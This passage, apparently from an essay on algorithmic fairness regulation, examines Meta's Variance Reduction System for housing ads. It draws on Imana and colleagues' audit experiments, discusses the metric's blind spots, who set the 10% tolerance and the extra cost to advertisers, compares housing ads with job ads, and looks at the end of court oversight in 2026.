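Imana and three colleagues, including Aleksandra Korolova, who had also worked on the 2019 experiments, ran each of their ads twice. They declared one copy to be a housing ad, so that Meta applied the Variance Reduction System to that copy and not the other. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers could not run those without the system. Instead they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, choosing products whose ads were likely to reach a skewed audience.

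They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20. Six ads, two characteristics (race and sex) and three separate audiences made 36 pairs, which cost about $1,440 in total.

The variance by race was above 10% without the system in all 18 pairs used to measure it, and with the system it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The results for sex were less striking because 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the system.

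These figures are somewhat circular. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. But an independent check supports the estimate. Meta could match only some of the people on the lists to accounts, and about 43% of those were Black, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. The evidence that the system reduced variance is therefore good, at least for these ads.

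However, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system than without it, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%. A landlord with a fixed budget therefore reaches fewer home-seekers. The two copies of each ad had to run on different audiences so that they would not bid against each other, which may explain some of the difference in any one pair.

The researchers also checked whether the groups that had been losing out gained anything. They used the hair-product ad, which the software had tended to show to Black women. In four of six comparisons, the audience became more balanced, but the ad reached fewer people in both groups, an outcome philosophers call levelling down. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, which did not alter their conclusions.

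### What equal delivery leaves out

Because the targets count impressions, an ad could go once to each of a hundred men and a hundred times to one woman and still count as perfectly balanced by sex. Counting people would fix this. The targets also count all ads equally, whatever their size. Meta had to keep 81% of the larger ads within the 10% limit for race, so it was free to choose which 19% could exceed it. Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in and calculated that the biggest 19% accounted for almost 79% of all impressions. They found no evidence that Meta had exempted its largest advertisers, but Guidehouse had each ad's impressions and variance and could have checked.

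The targets also cover only sex and race, while the Fair Housing Act protects people on seven grounds, including disability and having children. Software that steered ads for flats away from parents would not affect the variance figure. The government's complaint had alleged discrimination on all seven grounds, and once the system was in place, the government gave up all its existing claims under the Act that arose from that complaint. The limits on targeting did apply to the other five grounds, but nobody had to measure ad delivery for them.

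Housing discrimination can also happen before or after an ad is delivered. A letting agent who advertises only around a mostly white suburb will have a mostly white eligible audience, and a landlord can show an ad to everyone and still turn away Black applicants. No delivery system could prevent either. The false-precision objection would apply to anyone who read "95% of ads within the limit" as a statement about housing discrimination. It applies much less to the lawsuit, which alleged that the software made audiences unequal, because variance measures something close to that.

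A court could instead have barred Meta from using its predictions for housing ads at all. Imana and colleagues suggest the milder step of letting users switch off this kind of selection for housing, jobs and credit. That would be easier to explain than a variance target, but it would not remove the skew that comes from prices, so somebody would still need to measure who saw the ads.

### Who set the tolerance and who paid

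Meta and the Justice Department negotiated in private the 10% limit on variance and the allowance for one large ad in five to exceed it. Neither figure comes from the law. Meta presented the tests and proposed the targets, which probably reflect what the system could achieve at least as much as what home-seekers were owed. The judge adopted the targets as an order, but under the precedents both sides cited when seeking approval of the settlement, a judge should not intrude on the government's policy choices. The agreement gave tenants and fair-housing groups no part in setting the figures.

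The displacement objection therefore applies to the tolerance, but less strongly than to Anthropic's safety thresholds or the European draft on acceptable risk, where the company sets its own limit. In the Meta settlement, a public official had to agree to the tolerance, and anyone could read it afterwards.

Nobody seems to have negotiated over the cost to advertisers. Meta paid for the system and the reviewer, Guidehouse, but the agreement doesn't specify who should bear the higher price of reaching people, and Guidehouse received no information about that price. Imana and colleagues show that the cost was avoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 ads, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, these ads reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money.

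Meta might have reasons for not adopting this method. It would have to sort individual users by estimated race to decide which ad to show them, but it had told the government that it would use race estimates only for aggregate measurements. Some advertisers and users might object to this sorting more than to a 12% increase in cost. Meta chose between privacy and reach inside a bidding system that advertisers cannot inspect.

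### Housing ads compared with job ads

The best evidence about what made the metric effective comes from job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Meta voluntarily extended the system to these ads, so Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad with job and credit labels.

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
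| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the job and credit labels stayed above 10%, not much better than with no system. The test covered only one ad shown to three audiences, but the difference is large. Meta had the same software and formula in all three fields. Federal law also forbids discrimination in employment and lending, so a legal right was not enough by itself. Housing ads also had a binding target, regular reports and court oversight.

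That result supports the enforceability reply, but it depended on a law and a plaintiff, which the reply takes for granted. A measurement existed for job ads and had little effect. For housing ads, the Fair Housing Act gave the government grounds to sue before anyone had defined variance. The government could also sue without a complaint from the public. This mattered because people cannot complain about an ad they never saw, and New York's rejected job applicants face the same difficulty. HUD officials began this case themselves, and once Meta chose to fight the charge in federal court, the Attorney General was legally required to sue.

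The outside reviewer, Guidehouse, probably mattered less. It made false reporting riskier, but university researchers with no official role ran the experiments that measured ad delivery directly. The agreement set no automatic fine for missing a target. After one missed period Meta had to explain why, and after two in a row either side could start a dispute procedure that might end with the judge ordering a remedy. Meta never came close to that point in Guidehouse's published findings. The threat that mattered most was probably the original lawsuit, which would have resumed if Meta had refused to agree to any targets in 2022.

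### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither the Justice Department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system would keep operating to the same targets. Public updates had stopped well before then. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reviewer's reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. Its page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) was still dated 24 January 2025 a year later.

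Meta and Guidehouse may have kept reporting to the government, because the agreement required them to for its full term, but it did not require anyone to publish the reports. The updates stopped the week a new administration took office, which may be a coincidence.

The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, and the government gave up only the claims it had in 2022, so it could in principle sue over later conduct. President Trump's 2025 order giving adverse-impact cases a low priority makes such a suit less likely. The 2025 experiment relied only on tools that Meta offers to any advertiser, so outside researchers could repeat it for a similar sum and find out whether ads labelled as housing still reach a balanced audience without court oversight.
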